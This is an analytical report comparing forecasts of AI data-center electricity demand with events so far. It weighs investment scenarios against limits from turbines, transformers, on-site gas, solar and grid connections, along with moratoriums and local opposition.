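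After that, the labs could grow only about as fast as the industry. For their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, the whole world's compute would have to grow that fast too. Chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so investment would have to roughly triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1). Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

Shifts of existing compute between labs matter more for projections of the largest training run than for total electricity demand. When Anthropic rents a data center that xAI used before, Anthropic's compute grows but the building draws about the same power. Extrapolating one successful lab's growth to the whole industry would therefore overestimate demand.

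### If investment levels off

Financial analysts expect investment to stop growing soon. According to the consensus forecast reported by Vanguard, the large cloud companies will spend $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from then until 2030. Total AI investment in 2026 is about 30% higher than these companies' spending. If that ratio holds, the total would level off at around $1.5 trillion a year, or 5% of current US output.

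Spending of $1.5 trillion a year is enough to build about 50 GW a year. Worldwide AI capacity would reach roughly 260 GW at the end of 2030, not far below the AI Futures Project's 300 GW. It would then grow much more slowly, because a rising share of the money would go to replacing old chips. The same annual spending can sustain about 320 GW if chips last five years and buildings 15, or about 420 GW if chips last seven years. Compute would keep growing as chips improved, but electricity demand would hardly rise.

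Even this outcome would require about $1.5 trillion of revenue a year to cover the cost of 260 GW of facility power, using Epoch AI's yearly cost figure. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. If the two companies had to earn the full amount, their combined revenue would have to double every year until 2030. Their revenue has been growing faster than that, and other companies will earn part of the total, but investment could easily fall instead of leveling off if growth slows much further.

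### If AI replaces workers

If AI investment instead doubles every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it will reach $8 trillion in 2030. The world would then have about 560 GW of AI capacity, which would need to earn roughly $3.3 trillion a year. That is about 11% of current US GDP and far more than the world has ever spent on software in a year, but it is modest compared with the tens of trillions of dollars that white-collar workers earn annually.

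The case for such revenue is that a chip costs much less than a worker. At the efficiency of xAI's Colossus 2, 100 GW of IT power runs about 116 million H100-equivalents, so $850 billion a year would be about $7,300 for each. Patel's interviewer pointed out that if an H100 could do the work of a professional with a six-figure salary, it would pay for itself within months.

However, AI workers would not all earn that much. If each of those 116 million could do one person's job around the clock, together they would work as many hours as 500 million full-time employees, about three times the US workforce. This competition would push down the price of their work. The price could fall by more than 90% before the chips stopped covering their costs, so the argument has a wide margin for error. But it does depend on AI being able to do whole jobs.

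In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project predict that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is a report by the evaluation group METR, from which they infer that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its earlier pace. In August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. Most of their simpler extrapolations put automated AI research between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and warn that the modeling may contain errors.

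If they are right, the revenue could arrive before investment levels off and before the leading labs run out of other companies' compute to take over. But chip factories take years to build, so orders placed at the end of 2027 would add few chips before 2030. At today's prices, the $8 trillion in the example would buy 267 GW in 2030. That is more than the world's EUV machines could make chips for that year unless they became much faster, so much of the money would go into higher chip prices instead.

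The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow down. In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model over safety concerns and OpenAI called for a slower pace, according to news reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Customers could keep using existing models during a pause in training, so the pause would reduce electricity demand mainly by delaying the more capable models whose revenue is supposed to pay for the next round of chips.

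## Whether power plants and grid connections can be built in time

CSIS considers electricity the tightest limit on American computing capacity. Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Horton, by contrast, predicted in October 2026 that shortages of turbines and transformers would slow AI in the 2030s unless companies immediately started investing in power equipment.

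The two sides are partly arguing about different years. Epoch AI's case mainly covers growth to about 100 GW of US AI capacity in 2030. Horton is more concerned with the following five years, when the trend she extrapolates would rise from 50 GW to 500 GW.

### Paying more to get power sooner

US power generation has barely grown for two decades. Ostrovsky, who restated Epoch AI's case in July 2026, points out that demand did not grow either, so the slow growth does not show that the country can no longer build quickly. Electricity prices stayed roughly flat after inflation, so there was no shortage to fix. Since power is a small part of AI's cost, developers can afford to pay extra for new supply.

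The price of off-grid power is a good test of this argument. *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (Fowlie, 2026) reports that the pipeline company Williams is building two 200 MW gas plants on Meta's campus in Ohio, under a ten-year contract at a reported $140–160 per megawatt-hour. Grid power costs about $90–95. The difference is at most $70 per megawatt-hour, or about $610 million a year for a 1 GW data center running nonstop.

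*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, estimates that 1 GW of AI computing can bring in $10–12 billion a year. A grid connection can take four to seven years. A developer facing that wait would profit from off-grid power if it kept more than about 6% of that revenue after its other costs. Small turbines and engines to generate that power cost $1,500–2,000 per kW installed, so 1 GW of them costs up to $2 billion before spares, compared with about $30 billion for the data center.

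Texas provides some evidence that supply follows demand. Peak solar output on ERCOT's grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to the magazine Works in Progress. But the value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour. Each new solar farm therefore earns less than the last and adds little in the evening, when the grid needs power most.

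Flexible demand may be the cheapest option. To use the grid's estimated 76 GW of spare capacity, data centers would have to shut down for the equivalent of 22 hours a year. Losing 22 hours of revenue would cost a 1 GW data center $25–30 million, far less than the premium for off-grid gas. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, reports that many of Meta's own AI data centers already aim for only 99% uptime, which allows 88 hours offline a year.

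Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Market rules are part of the problem. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that markets can reward power plants for cutting output when there is too much electricity, but have no comparable way to reward large customers for cutting demand when there is too little. The 76 GW is also a one-time gain, equal to about five years of growth in BloombergNEF's forecast.

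### Horton's case about factories

Horton argues that money cannot quickly shorten delivery times. Waits of more than five years are now common for large gas turbines. High-voltage transformers, which change the voltage so that power can travel between plants, lines and customers, have recently taken five years or more, and many are custom-made for one site. Developers have used portable turbines to avoid the wait, but delivery times for these are also growing as more companies want them.

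Some manufacturers are building more factories. Hitachi Energy, for example, is investing $528 million in a transformer factory in Mississippi. But Horton thinks the industry is right to fear a repeat of 2000–2005, when developers added more than 200 GW of US power plants and demand fell short. Deregulation also made it harder to predict how many transformers utilities would need. By 2005, ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, was closing plants and cutting a tenth of the jobs in its transformer business.

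A long wait does not slow growth if customers order early enough. A transformer ordered now with a five-year wait would arrive in late 2031, well before 2035. But if AI capacity grows tenfold every five years, a company facing a five-year wait has to order equipment for ten times its present capacity, compared with two and a half times for a two-year wait. Very few companies are sure enough of demand to place the larger order, and a manufacturer that builds a factory to fill it could end up like ABB.

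Utilities have begun to plan for growth. The Next Web (2026) reports that most of 51 utilities named data centers as a top reason for their investment plans. It is less clear whether equipment makers will expand as readily.

### How long the waits are

Estimates of the wait for equipment differ, partly because they cover different equipment. *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026), from the New York University research institute NYU DRI, reports that the wait for transformers was 24 to 30 months before the AI boom and is now four or five years. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate three to four years for both gas turbines and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, up from about 18 months.

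| Equipment | Wait for delivery |
|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 3–4 years (Ontiveros and colleagues), over 5 years (Horton) |
| High-voltage transformers | 3–4 years (Ontiveros and colleagues), 4–5 years (NYU DRI), 5 years or more (Horton) |
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | 18–36 months (Pandey and colleagues) |
| Small industrial turbines | 12–36 months, or under 12 if used (Pandey and colleagues) |
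| Gas engines | 15–24 months (Pandey and colleagues) |

The shorter waits for small machines support Epoch AI's case. By December 2025, twelve suppliers had each won orders for more than 400 MW of on-site gas generation at US data centers. They included companies from outside the usual power business. Wärtsilä, which makes ship engines, had contracts for 800 MW, and Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, had agreed to supply 1.2 GW of turbines to the data center developer Crusoe. Six months later, Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that getting around the limits of the main turbine makers had proved "far easier than many had feared".

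A large plant built from small machines needs a lot of maintenance. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a 2 GW plant made up of 5 MW engines would need 500 of them, including spares, and over 2,000 maintenance visits a year. But engines would be easier than turbines to produce in large numbers. Turbine blades need special nickel alloys and scarce materials such as yttrium, whose export China restricts. Engines run cooler and depend much less on these materials.

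### Gas plants at data centers

On-site gas is the most immediate test of Epoch AI's argument. Under BloombergNEF's forecast, data centers will need 48 GW of it by 2035, or 39% of the 124 GW that developers have announced. This forecast assumes that the grid connects 10 GW of data centers a year. If the grid connected only 7.1 GW a year, the record according to Tom's Hardware, the need for on-site gas would rise to about 77 GW. This is 62% of the announced total and more than all the capacity with a target opening date.

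Very little of it is running yet. Fowlie cites the data company Cleanview's count of about 2 GW in operation and 90 GW announced or planned. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October, while capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. If Fowlie's 2 GW dates from June, as the 90 GW does, close to 4 GW was running by October. Reaching 48 GW in 2035 would then take about 5 GW of new plants a year, which looks achievable at the present pace.

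The on-site plants need air-pollution permits as well as equipment, and a permit can take a year or more even in Texas. Pandey and colleagues report that permitting delayed one of the gigawatt-scale sites planned for OpenAI.

### Solar power without the grid

Solar panels and batteries avoid both the gas turbine shortage and air permits. The white paper *Offgrid AI* proposes powering data centers with private networks of them. Horton agrees that factories can make both quickly and that the idea could work for a 100 MW data center. At gigawatt scale, however, she thinks a private network would need the same custom-built transformers as the grid, so developers would still have to wait.

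The solar sites would also be very large. At 10 watts per square meter, supplying a steady 1 GW takes about 100 square kilometers of land and 5 GW of panels. Supplying that power through a 14-hour winter night takes 14 GWh of batteries, 3.5 times what a typical four-hour battery of the same power holds. Cloudy weeks require more storage or a backup gas plant.

Developers might get around Horton's objection by building ten separate 100 MW networks and linking their computers by fiber. Epoch AI's study of training across many sites suggests that the computing could work, though no one has shown that this approach would be cheaper or faster than gas. Her objection also applies to large private gas networks. OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW on-site gas plant in Texas in October 2025, and its construction will show how much transformers delay a project of that size.

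Fowlie notes that developers have so far chosen gas for nearly all the off-grid capacity under construction, even in West Texas, where land is cheap and sunny. She guesses that they choose it for speed, because a solar project needs panels, inverters and batteries to arrive together and is hard to move to the next site. Developers can move small gas turbines more easily, and xAI has already reused some from its first Colossus data center at Colossus 2.

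### RAND's estimate of new supply

Announced power plants are as uncertain as announced data centers. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* reports RAND's estimate that US developers plan 151 GW of new capacity on the grid and 149 GW at customers' sites by 2030. RAND expects a net gain of only 82 GW (33 GW on the grid and 49 GW on site) after allowing for cancellations, retiring plants and reliability.

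Whether that is enough depends on the demand forecast. At PJM's assumed 70% utilization and with a reserve margin of 20%, each gigawatt of data centers needs

0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 GW of reliable supply.

BloombergNEF forecasts about 71 GW of new data centers between the end of 2025 and 2030, which would need 60 GW of supply. The 82 GW of supply that RAND expects would cover this and leave 22 GW for other growth. SemiAnalysis expects annual data center additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. If they rise steadily, they would total about 260 GW and need 220 GW of supply, well over twice what RAND expects.

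Ontiveros and colleagues are more optimistic than RAND about the grid, but still expect it to fall behind demand. They estimate that the power planners can rely on when supply is tightest will grow by a net of about 15 GW a year, rising to over 20 GW a year by 2030. New gas plants will add less than 10 GW a year in 2026 and 2027. Solar and batteries will each add over 20 GW a year, but solar output is low in the evening, and four-hour batteries do little during a longer shortage.

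Projects can also fail after they have permission to connect. In PJM's region, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of power plants with signed connection agreements since 2020. Plants totaling another 57 GW have signed agreements or been offered them, so shortening the queue would not be enough to get those plants built.

RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates how much more capacity the country could gain from reforms by 2030. The researchers started with 66 obstacles and kept 17 that the federal government could help remove in time.

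| Reform | Possible gain by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Faster permits and more use of federal land | 16–54 GW |
| Faster grid connections, including sharing or reusing existing ones | 65–130 GW |
| Technology that lets existing lines carry more power | up to about 7 GW |
| Backup and on-site generators that help in emergencies | 11–106 GW |
| All four | 92–297 GW |

The largest gains come from using existing connections better. A gas plant that runs for a few hundred hours a year leaves its grid connection idle the rest of the time, and a new solar farm or battery could share it. *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025), another RAND paper, similarly recommends relying on existing assets before 2030, because permits, regulation and supply chains limit new construction.

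The total is just the sum of the four ranges, so reaching 297 GW would require every reform to achieve its maximum in under five years. RAND warns that the obstacles depend on one another, and faster permits do little for a plant that then waits years for a connection. Some rules are already changing. Latitude Media reports that in December 2025 federal regulators ordered PJM to let data centers locate at power plants, potentially without waiting for new transmission lines.

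### Build rates for 194 and 500 gigawatts

BloombergNEF forecasts 194 GW of data centers by 2035, which means adding about 15 GW a year over ten years. At 0.84 GW of reliable supply for each gigawatt of data centers, that requires about 12 GW of supply a year. Growing AI capacity from 5 GW to 500 GW over the same period, not counting ordinary data centers, would mean adding an average of 50 GW a year, which requires 42 GW of supply a year.

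When capacity grows exponentially, the average yearly addition understates the difficulty, because most of the construction comes at the end. If capacity grows by a factor of 1.58 each year and reaches 500 GW in 2035, developers add about 184 GW in the last year and need 155 GW of new supply to power it.

| | GW per year |
|---|---|
| Supply needed for 194 GW by 2035 | 12 |
| Supply needed for 500 GW by 2035, on average | 42 |
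| Supply needed for 500 GW, in 2035 alone | 155 |
| US net additions of reliable capacity now (Ontiveros and colleagues) | 15 |
| US power plants built, 2000–2005 | roughly 35–40 |
| Chinese coal and gas plants, 2024 | 54 |
| All Chinese power plants, 2024 | 429 |

The first path is close to what the United States already builds, though data centers would take most of the new supply. The second would require the country to build slightly faster than it did in the 2000–2005 boom for ten years, starting from a much lower rate of gas plant construction. If the grid still connected only 10 GW of data centers a year, about 395 GW would need on-site power, over three times what developers have announced.

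The Chinese figures come from Climate Energy Finance, a research group, as reported by Delaware Valley Journal. China added 429 GW, about ten times as much as the United States, but 83% of it was wind and solar. At an average output of 20%, the wind and solar plants would supply 71 GW. At a 70% load factor, the 500 GW path needs average output to grow by about 35 GW a year over the whole period, which is less than China already adds. In the last year, however, average demand would rise by 129 GW, more than even China's pace could meet.

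China has shown that the average pace is physically possible for a country with enough factories and workers. The United States has fewer of both, and Anthropic lists labor shortages and dependence on imported parts among the risks to its power supply. According to NYU DRI, China is the largest producer of the transformers and switchgear that connect data centers to the grid.

Money is less of a problem. At $2,000 per kW, the 416 GW of supply for the 500 GW path would cost about $830 billion, compared with about $15 trillion for the data centers themselves. An AI industry that could pay for the data centers could also pay manufacturers to build turbine and transformer factories in advance, and could bear the loss if demand fell short. Epoch AI's argument supports Horton's proposed remedy, but it does not show that companies will place the orders in time. There is fairly good evidence that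 power supply can grow enough to reach BloombergNEF's forecast, but 500 GW by 2035 looks unlikely unless factories begin expanding on a much larger scale within the next few years.

### Moratoriums and calls to slow AI

Moratoriums can limit where companies build data centers, even when they have the money and equipment. New York State placed a moratorium on new data centers in July 2026. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a federal moratorium on data centers above 20 MW, citing jobs, AI safety and the environment. An August news roundup in Faster, Please! reported that opponents have filed lawsuits calling moratoriums unconstitutional.

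A moratorium in one state will probably move much of the construction elsewhere. When Tennessee could not issue a permit in time, xAI built a gas plant just across the border in Mississippi. A federal limit would be much harder to avoid, and if set at 20 MW, it would cover almost every large AI project.

Fines have less effect. New Jersey fined the developer DataOne $1.1 million in September after satellite pictures revealed 62 gas generators at its data center. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 1 GW AI data center brings in more than that in an hour. Fowlie argues that penalties based only on pollution damage are too weak when companies value speed far more than the public does.

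This opposition is partly about pollution and bills. Ostrovsky cites University of Tennessee research that found a spike in nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, near xAI's first Memphis data center after its turbines arrived. Wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and data centers contributed up to a quarter of that rise, according to a market monitor. Developers can reduce both problems by fitting pollution controls and paying for grid upgrades.

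Fear of AI itself is harder to address. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, from the research group FAR.AI, a former US congressman says that polls find 70–90% of Americans skeptical of AI. He doubts that people will pay perhaps a trillion dollars to modernize the grid, or accept a nuclear plant nearby, for a technology whose makers say it will take their jobs. Such opposition could limit construction more as AI improves, because the progress that raises demand for power would also threaten more jobs.

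Some leading AI companies now want to slow down too. In Fowlie's account of the race, companies pay heavily for speed because a company that gets ahead takes much of its gain from rivals. This suggests that if they all agreed to slow down, they would have less reason to pay extra for off-grid gas power, and more of them would wait for grid connections. Turbine and transformer makers would also receive fewer orders and have less reason to expand, so the shortages Horton describes could be worse if rapid growth later resumed.

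## How the projections compare with events so far

It is too early to check forecasts for 2035, but several forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be compared with what happened. Those based on compute growth have mostly been about right or too low. Energy forecasters have raised their US projections sharply, though many of the data centers included in the new projections are behind schedule.

### The 1-gigawatt cluster

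Aschenbrenner projected in June 2024 that the largest cluster of 2026 would have 1 million H100-equivalents, draw 1 GW and cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts xAI's Memphis site in mid-2026 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 946 MW of IT power and a cost of $35.8 billion. Aschenbrenner's 1 GW included cooling and other overhead, which would bring Colossus 2's total power to about 1.3 GW. By that measure, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, probably passed 1 GW in March.

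The date when a site first passed 1 GW of IT power is less clear. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates this to October 19, 2026, but estimates the date using a rule of thumb. In the latest satellite image, from June, the last two buildings had roofs but their generators and cooling equipment were unfinished, and Epoch AI added several months for the remaining work. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, so at least one site has probably passed 1 GW.

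Anthropic, xAI and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2, however, so the largest single training run may use much less than a gigawatt.

Aschenbrenner was right about 2026 partly because two errors canceled out. He put the largest cluster of 2024 at 100 MW, but Google's Papillion site in Nebraska already had 237 MW of IT power that August. He also expected the largest cluster's power to grow 3.2 times a year, but it has grown 2.3 times a year. The growth rate is about 2.7 times a year if measured from xAI's first Colossus, which had 139 MW in September 2024, instead of from Papillion.

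Slower growth matters more for his later dates. He projected a 10 GW cluster for 2028, but the largest site that Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW of IT power. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a deal for a site of that size, but Epoch AI counts planned sites only once construction has started.

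RAND was more cautious about single sites, expecting training to demand up to 1 GW in one location by 2028, according to TweakTown. A site of that size already existed in 2026, though a single training run may not have used all of it.

Dubach scored Aschenbrenner's whole essay against events up to May 2026. Most of its forecasts about technology and infrastructure had held up or were on track, while most of its political forecasts had not. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to absorb the leading AI companies by 2027 or 2028 and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Neither has happened, so private investors would have to pay for the larger clusters.

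### AI's share of electricity in 2026

Aschenbrenner's other table has AI worldwide using the equivalent of 5% of US electricity production in 2026, or about 212 TWh.

Epoch AI's chip counts give a slightly higher figure. If AI capacity grew from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to 54 GW a year later, it averaged about 41 GW over the year. At 60–80% of capacity, the chips would use 214–286 TWh, or 5–7% of the production total he used. According to the IEA, AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh in 2025, and another year of 50% growth would bring that to about 230 TWh, or 5.5%.

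Many readers would take his 5% to mean AI inside the United States, but that would make it too high. If 64% of the chips are there, they use 137–183 TWh, or 3–4% of US consumption. The American Public Power Association puts all US data centers at 76 TWh in 2018, before the AI boom, and projects 250 TWh for 2026. If ordinary computing uses at least as much as it did in 2018, AI uses at most roughly 174 TWh, or about 4%.

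His projection for spending was less accurate than his projection for power. His table has $500 billion of AI investment in 2026, while Horton cites an estimate of $800 billion a year for data centers alone. Power was added roughly on schedule but cost much more than he projected. His projections for 2028 and 2030 are therefore harder to reach, because each additional gigawatt will also cost more than he assumed.

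### RAND's 21 gigawatts

RAND projected about 21 GW for AI data centers worldwide in 2025, according to ITU. Epoch AI estimates 30 GW at the end of that year. A smaller allowance for overhead would lower that estimate to 24 GW, and some of the chips counted were not yet running.

The IEA's figures suggest that 30 GW is closer to the actual capacity. Using 155 TWh in a year is an average draw of 17.7 GW. With use growing 50% a year, the average draw would have reached about 21.5 GW by December 2025. If data centers draw 70–80% of their capacity on average, that implies 27–31 GW of capacity, so RAND's figure was probably too low by a quarter to a third.

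Other compute-based forecasts were lower still. The AI Futures Project expected 15 GW worldwide at the end of 2025. EPRI and Epoch AI started from 10 GW at the beginning of 2025, which would have grown to 17 GW by the end of the year at the fastest growth rate they tried. S&P Global quoted EPRI and Epoch AI's US figure of 5 GW in August 2025, when chip sales already implied two or three times as much.

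Growth seems to have continued in 2026. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracks held 44% of the world's AI compute. By late November its list had grown from 86 sites to 99, with a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW. If those 99 sites still held 44%, and used about as much power per unit of compute as other sites, the world total would be about 46 GW. Reaching RAND's 68 GW by the end of 2027 would then require growth of only about 1.4 times a year, so that forecast will probably be too low as well.

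### Extending the record-site trend

The record for IT power at a single site was 946 MW in June 2026. It would take 3.4 more doublings to reach 10 GW and 6.7 to reach 100 GW. If the record doubles every ten months, the rate Epoch AI found, it would reach 10 GW in spring 2029 and 100 GW at the start of 2032.

Aschenbrenner projected 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. With cooling and other overhead included, as in his figures, the trend would reach each level about four months earlier. That puts 10 GW around the end of 2028, almost on his schedule, but 100 GW not until the autumn of 2031.

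Small changes in the doubling time move the later date by years.

| Record doubles every | 10 GW of IT power | 100 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | September 2028 | December 2030 |
| 10 months | April 2029 | January 2032 |
| 13 months | February 2030 | September 2033 |
| 20 months | February 2032 | August 2037 |

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the doubling time is eight to 13 months. The 20-month figure comes from a separate trend fitted to five sites expected to set records by May 2028. The two sites due by early 2027 are roughly on the ten-month trend, but the three due in 2028 have about half the power expected from that trend. Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW in late November, was already about 10% below it.

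None of these dates is a forecast. The trend is based on six records, three of them set by New Carlisle, and the power and date of each are uncertain. When Epoch AI varied the power and dates within their margins of error, the growth rate ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year. Epoch AI calls the planned sites weak evidence of a slowdown, since there are only five and their opening dates may change.

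The trend also doesn't account for limits on money, chips or power lines. At about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, a site with 100 GW of IT power would cost around $4 trillion. A company that could afford this would probably spread the capacity over many sites, so the single-site record could level off while AI's total power kept rising. By the start of 2030, the trend gives 18 GW at one site, which is more than the 4–16 GW that Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects for the largest training run that year.

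### Revised forecasts for 2030 and 2035

In April 2025, BloombergNEF expected US data centers' electricity demand to reach about 78 GW in 2035. Energy Connects reported that December that the forecast had risen 36%, to 106 GW, and in July 2026 BloombergNEF raised it another 83%, to 194 GW.

451 Research, a group at S&P Global, made a similar change, and one of its forecasts can already be checked. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that the group predicted in June 2025 that US data centers would need 58 GW of grid power by the end of the year. The total, including cryptocurrency mining, reached 64.4 GW, which is 11% above the forecast and a large error for a prediction made six months ahead.

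The IEA's projection of world data centre electricity use in 2030 has changed little. It was 945 TWh in the April 2025 base case (Prasad, Kim and Wagner, 2026, *Powering Data*), 950 TWh in the agency's 2026 report on AI, and roughly 1,000 TWh in its November outlook.

| Forecast | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, US capacity in 2035 | 78 GW (April 2025) | 194 GW (July 2026) | +149% |
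| BloombergNEF, US capacity in 2030 | 78 GW (December 2025) | 118 GW (July 2026) | +52% |
| 451 Research, US grid power in 2030 | 117 GW (June 2025) | 183 GW (April 2026) | +56% |
| IEA, world electricity use in 2030 | 945 TWh (April 2025) | about 1,000 TWh (November 2026) | +6% |

BloombergNEF raised its 2035 forecast by 88 GW in July, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects since December. The revision therefore mostly reflects new plans, and widespread cancellations could reverse it. Still, two large increases in a row suggest that the method allowed too little for unannounced projects, since a forecaster who allowed for them properly would revise downward about as often as upward.

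The IEA may have kept its projection steady because it judged the boom correctly from the start. Growth of 17% in 2025 is close to the 14% a year needed to reach its projected 950 TWh. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that efficiency per task is improving at a record rate, but that more people are using AI for more demanding work. Another possible explanation is that the agency has been slow to use new data about the United States.

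A new study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory supports the second explanation. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521–843 TWh. The IEA's 2025 report used much the same method but projected about 430 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips manufacturers will ship.

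If the United States used 649 TWh of a world total of 1,000 TWh, only 351 TWh would be left for all other countries combined. Those countries used about 267 TWh in 2025, so their use would have to grow by less than 6% a year. That seems too slow, so one of the two projections is probably wrong. The US projection could be the wrong one, because Smith and colleagues assume that all the custom AI chips made for companies such as Google and Amazon go to US data centers.

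### Forecasts that were too high

Some recent forecasts were too high. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* cites an estimate that the world's data centers could use nearly 1,050 TWh in 2026. The IEA's figure for 2025 is 485 TWh, which would grow to only about 570 TWh in 2026 at last year's rate. But Our World in Data shows another series that includes cryptocurrency mining, and its 2025 figure is 788 TWh. If the 1,050 TWh estimate also included mining, it was too high by about a sixth rather than nearly half.

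Berkeley Lab has also lowered its estimate of US data center electricity use in 2024 to 192 TWh, at the low end of the range it published that December, mainly because companies had bought fewer AI chips than it thought. Forecasts of the number of chips shipped in 2030 have fallen by as much as half, while forecasts of revenue from them have risen. Manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips, so a forecast based on the number of chips, with the power of each held constant, would have been badly wrong.

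The larger historical errors came from utilities. US electricity use grew by about 7% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, doubling each decade, and utilities planned for that rate to continue. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to between 2% and 3%. After ten years, a utility that built for 7% growth would have had about 50% more capacity than it needed. Utilities canceled dozens of nuclear plants, some partly built, and in 1983 a public power agency in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the canceled plants.

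In the power-plant boom around 2000, by contrast, independent developers built many of the plants to sell power at market prices, so their investors bore much of the loss from the glut that followed. Equipment makers such as ABB suffered too. California had rolling blackouts in early 2001, in the middle of that boom, so today's shortage of power does not rule out a glut a few years from now.

In the 1970s, the utilities whose forecasts were wrong had extrapolated demand from millions of customers who had made no commitments. Data center developers, by contrast, sign contracts and spend billions of dollars on chips before they draw any power. These commitments make a large error less likely over the next two or three years, but they provide little evidence about demand in the 2030s, for which few customers have signed anything.

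### Data centers due in 2026

Many of the data centers planned for 2026 are late. Horton cites a Bloomberg count from around April that found developers had started building only a third of the 12 GW of campuses due that year. A typical data center takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits, so most of the other 8 GW could not have opened on time. The Information also reports that power for the largest AI sites is arriving much more slowly than the announcements did.

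Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) reports that about 72% of data centers due within a year have opened on time in the past. The bank's analysts expect the on-time share to fall to about 60% of capacity for the coming year and 50% over two years. They blame shortages of equipment and labor, and developers who apply in several regions but build in only one.

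The analysts still forecast record growth of 13.6 GW in 2026, up from 8.5 GW in 2025. Only 2.2 GW opened in the first quarter. At that pace, the year's total would be 8.8 GW, barely more than in 2025. Meeting the forecast would take an average of about 3.8 GW in each remaining quarter.

Delays vary by site. In January 2026, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to exceed 1,360 MW by late that year, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). In late November the site had 676 MW of IT power, or perhaps 800 MW with cooling. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch AI's data, now lists July 2028 as the date the site will reach a total of 1,328 MW. By contrast, OpenAI's campus in Abilene appears to have reached about 1.15 GW by November, close to the 1.2 GW planned for 2026.

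Delays would reduce US capacity in 2035 much less than cancellations would. If every project in BloombergNEF's forecast opened a year late, capacity in 2035 would be about 15 GW (8%) lower. If developers canceled a third of the planned growth, capacity would be about 49 GW lower. Missed opening dates in 2026 do not show which of those projects will eventually open.

### What two years can show about 2035

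US data centers' electricity use is uncertain even for 2025. The American Public Power Association puts it at 224 TWh, while Canary Media reports a count of nearly 313 TWh, 40% higher. A forecast 20% above the lower count would be too high by that count but too low by the other.

That uncertainty makes it hard to tell exponential growth from linear growth. Suppose AI capacity worldwide rose from 30 GW to 54 GW in 2026. It might keep growing by 80% a year, or it might keep adding 24 GW a year.

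| End of year | 1.8 times a year | 24 GW a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 54 GW | 54 GW | 1.0 |
| 2027 | 97 GW | 78 GW | 1.2 |
| 2028 | 175 GW | 102 GW | 1.7 |
| 2035 | 10,700 GW | 270 GW | 40 |

The paths are identical at the end of 2026, and their gap in 2027 is smaller than the disagreement about US electricity use in 2025. The difference would not be large enough to see clearly until around the end of 2028. By 2035, one path exceeds three times the world's current electricity supply, while the other is lower than Europe 2031's forecast for 2031.

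The forecasts that can be checked so far were relatively easy to make. When Aschenbrenner wrote in mid-2024, companies were already ordering chips and choosing sites for 2026. His forecast for 2028 is a harder test, because it requires a cluster about four times as large as any site now under construction. Data from the past two years are strong evidence against the view that efficiency gains would soon stop AI's power demand from growing. They do not show whether investors will keep funding that growth after 2030, or whether AI will by then be doing enough of the economy's work to pay for it.
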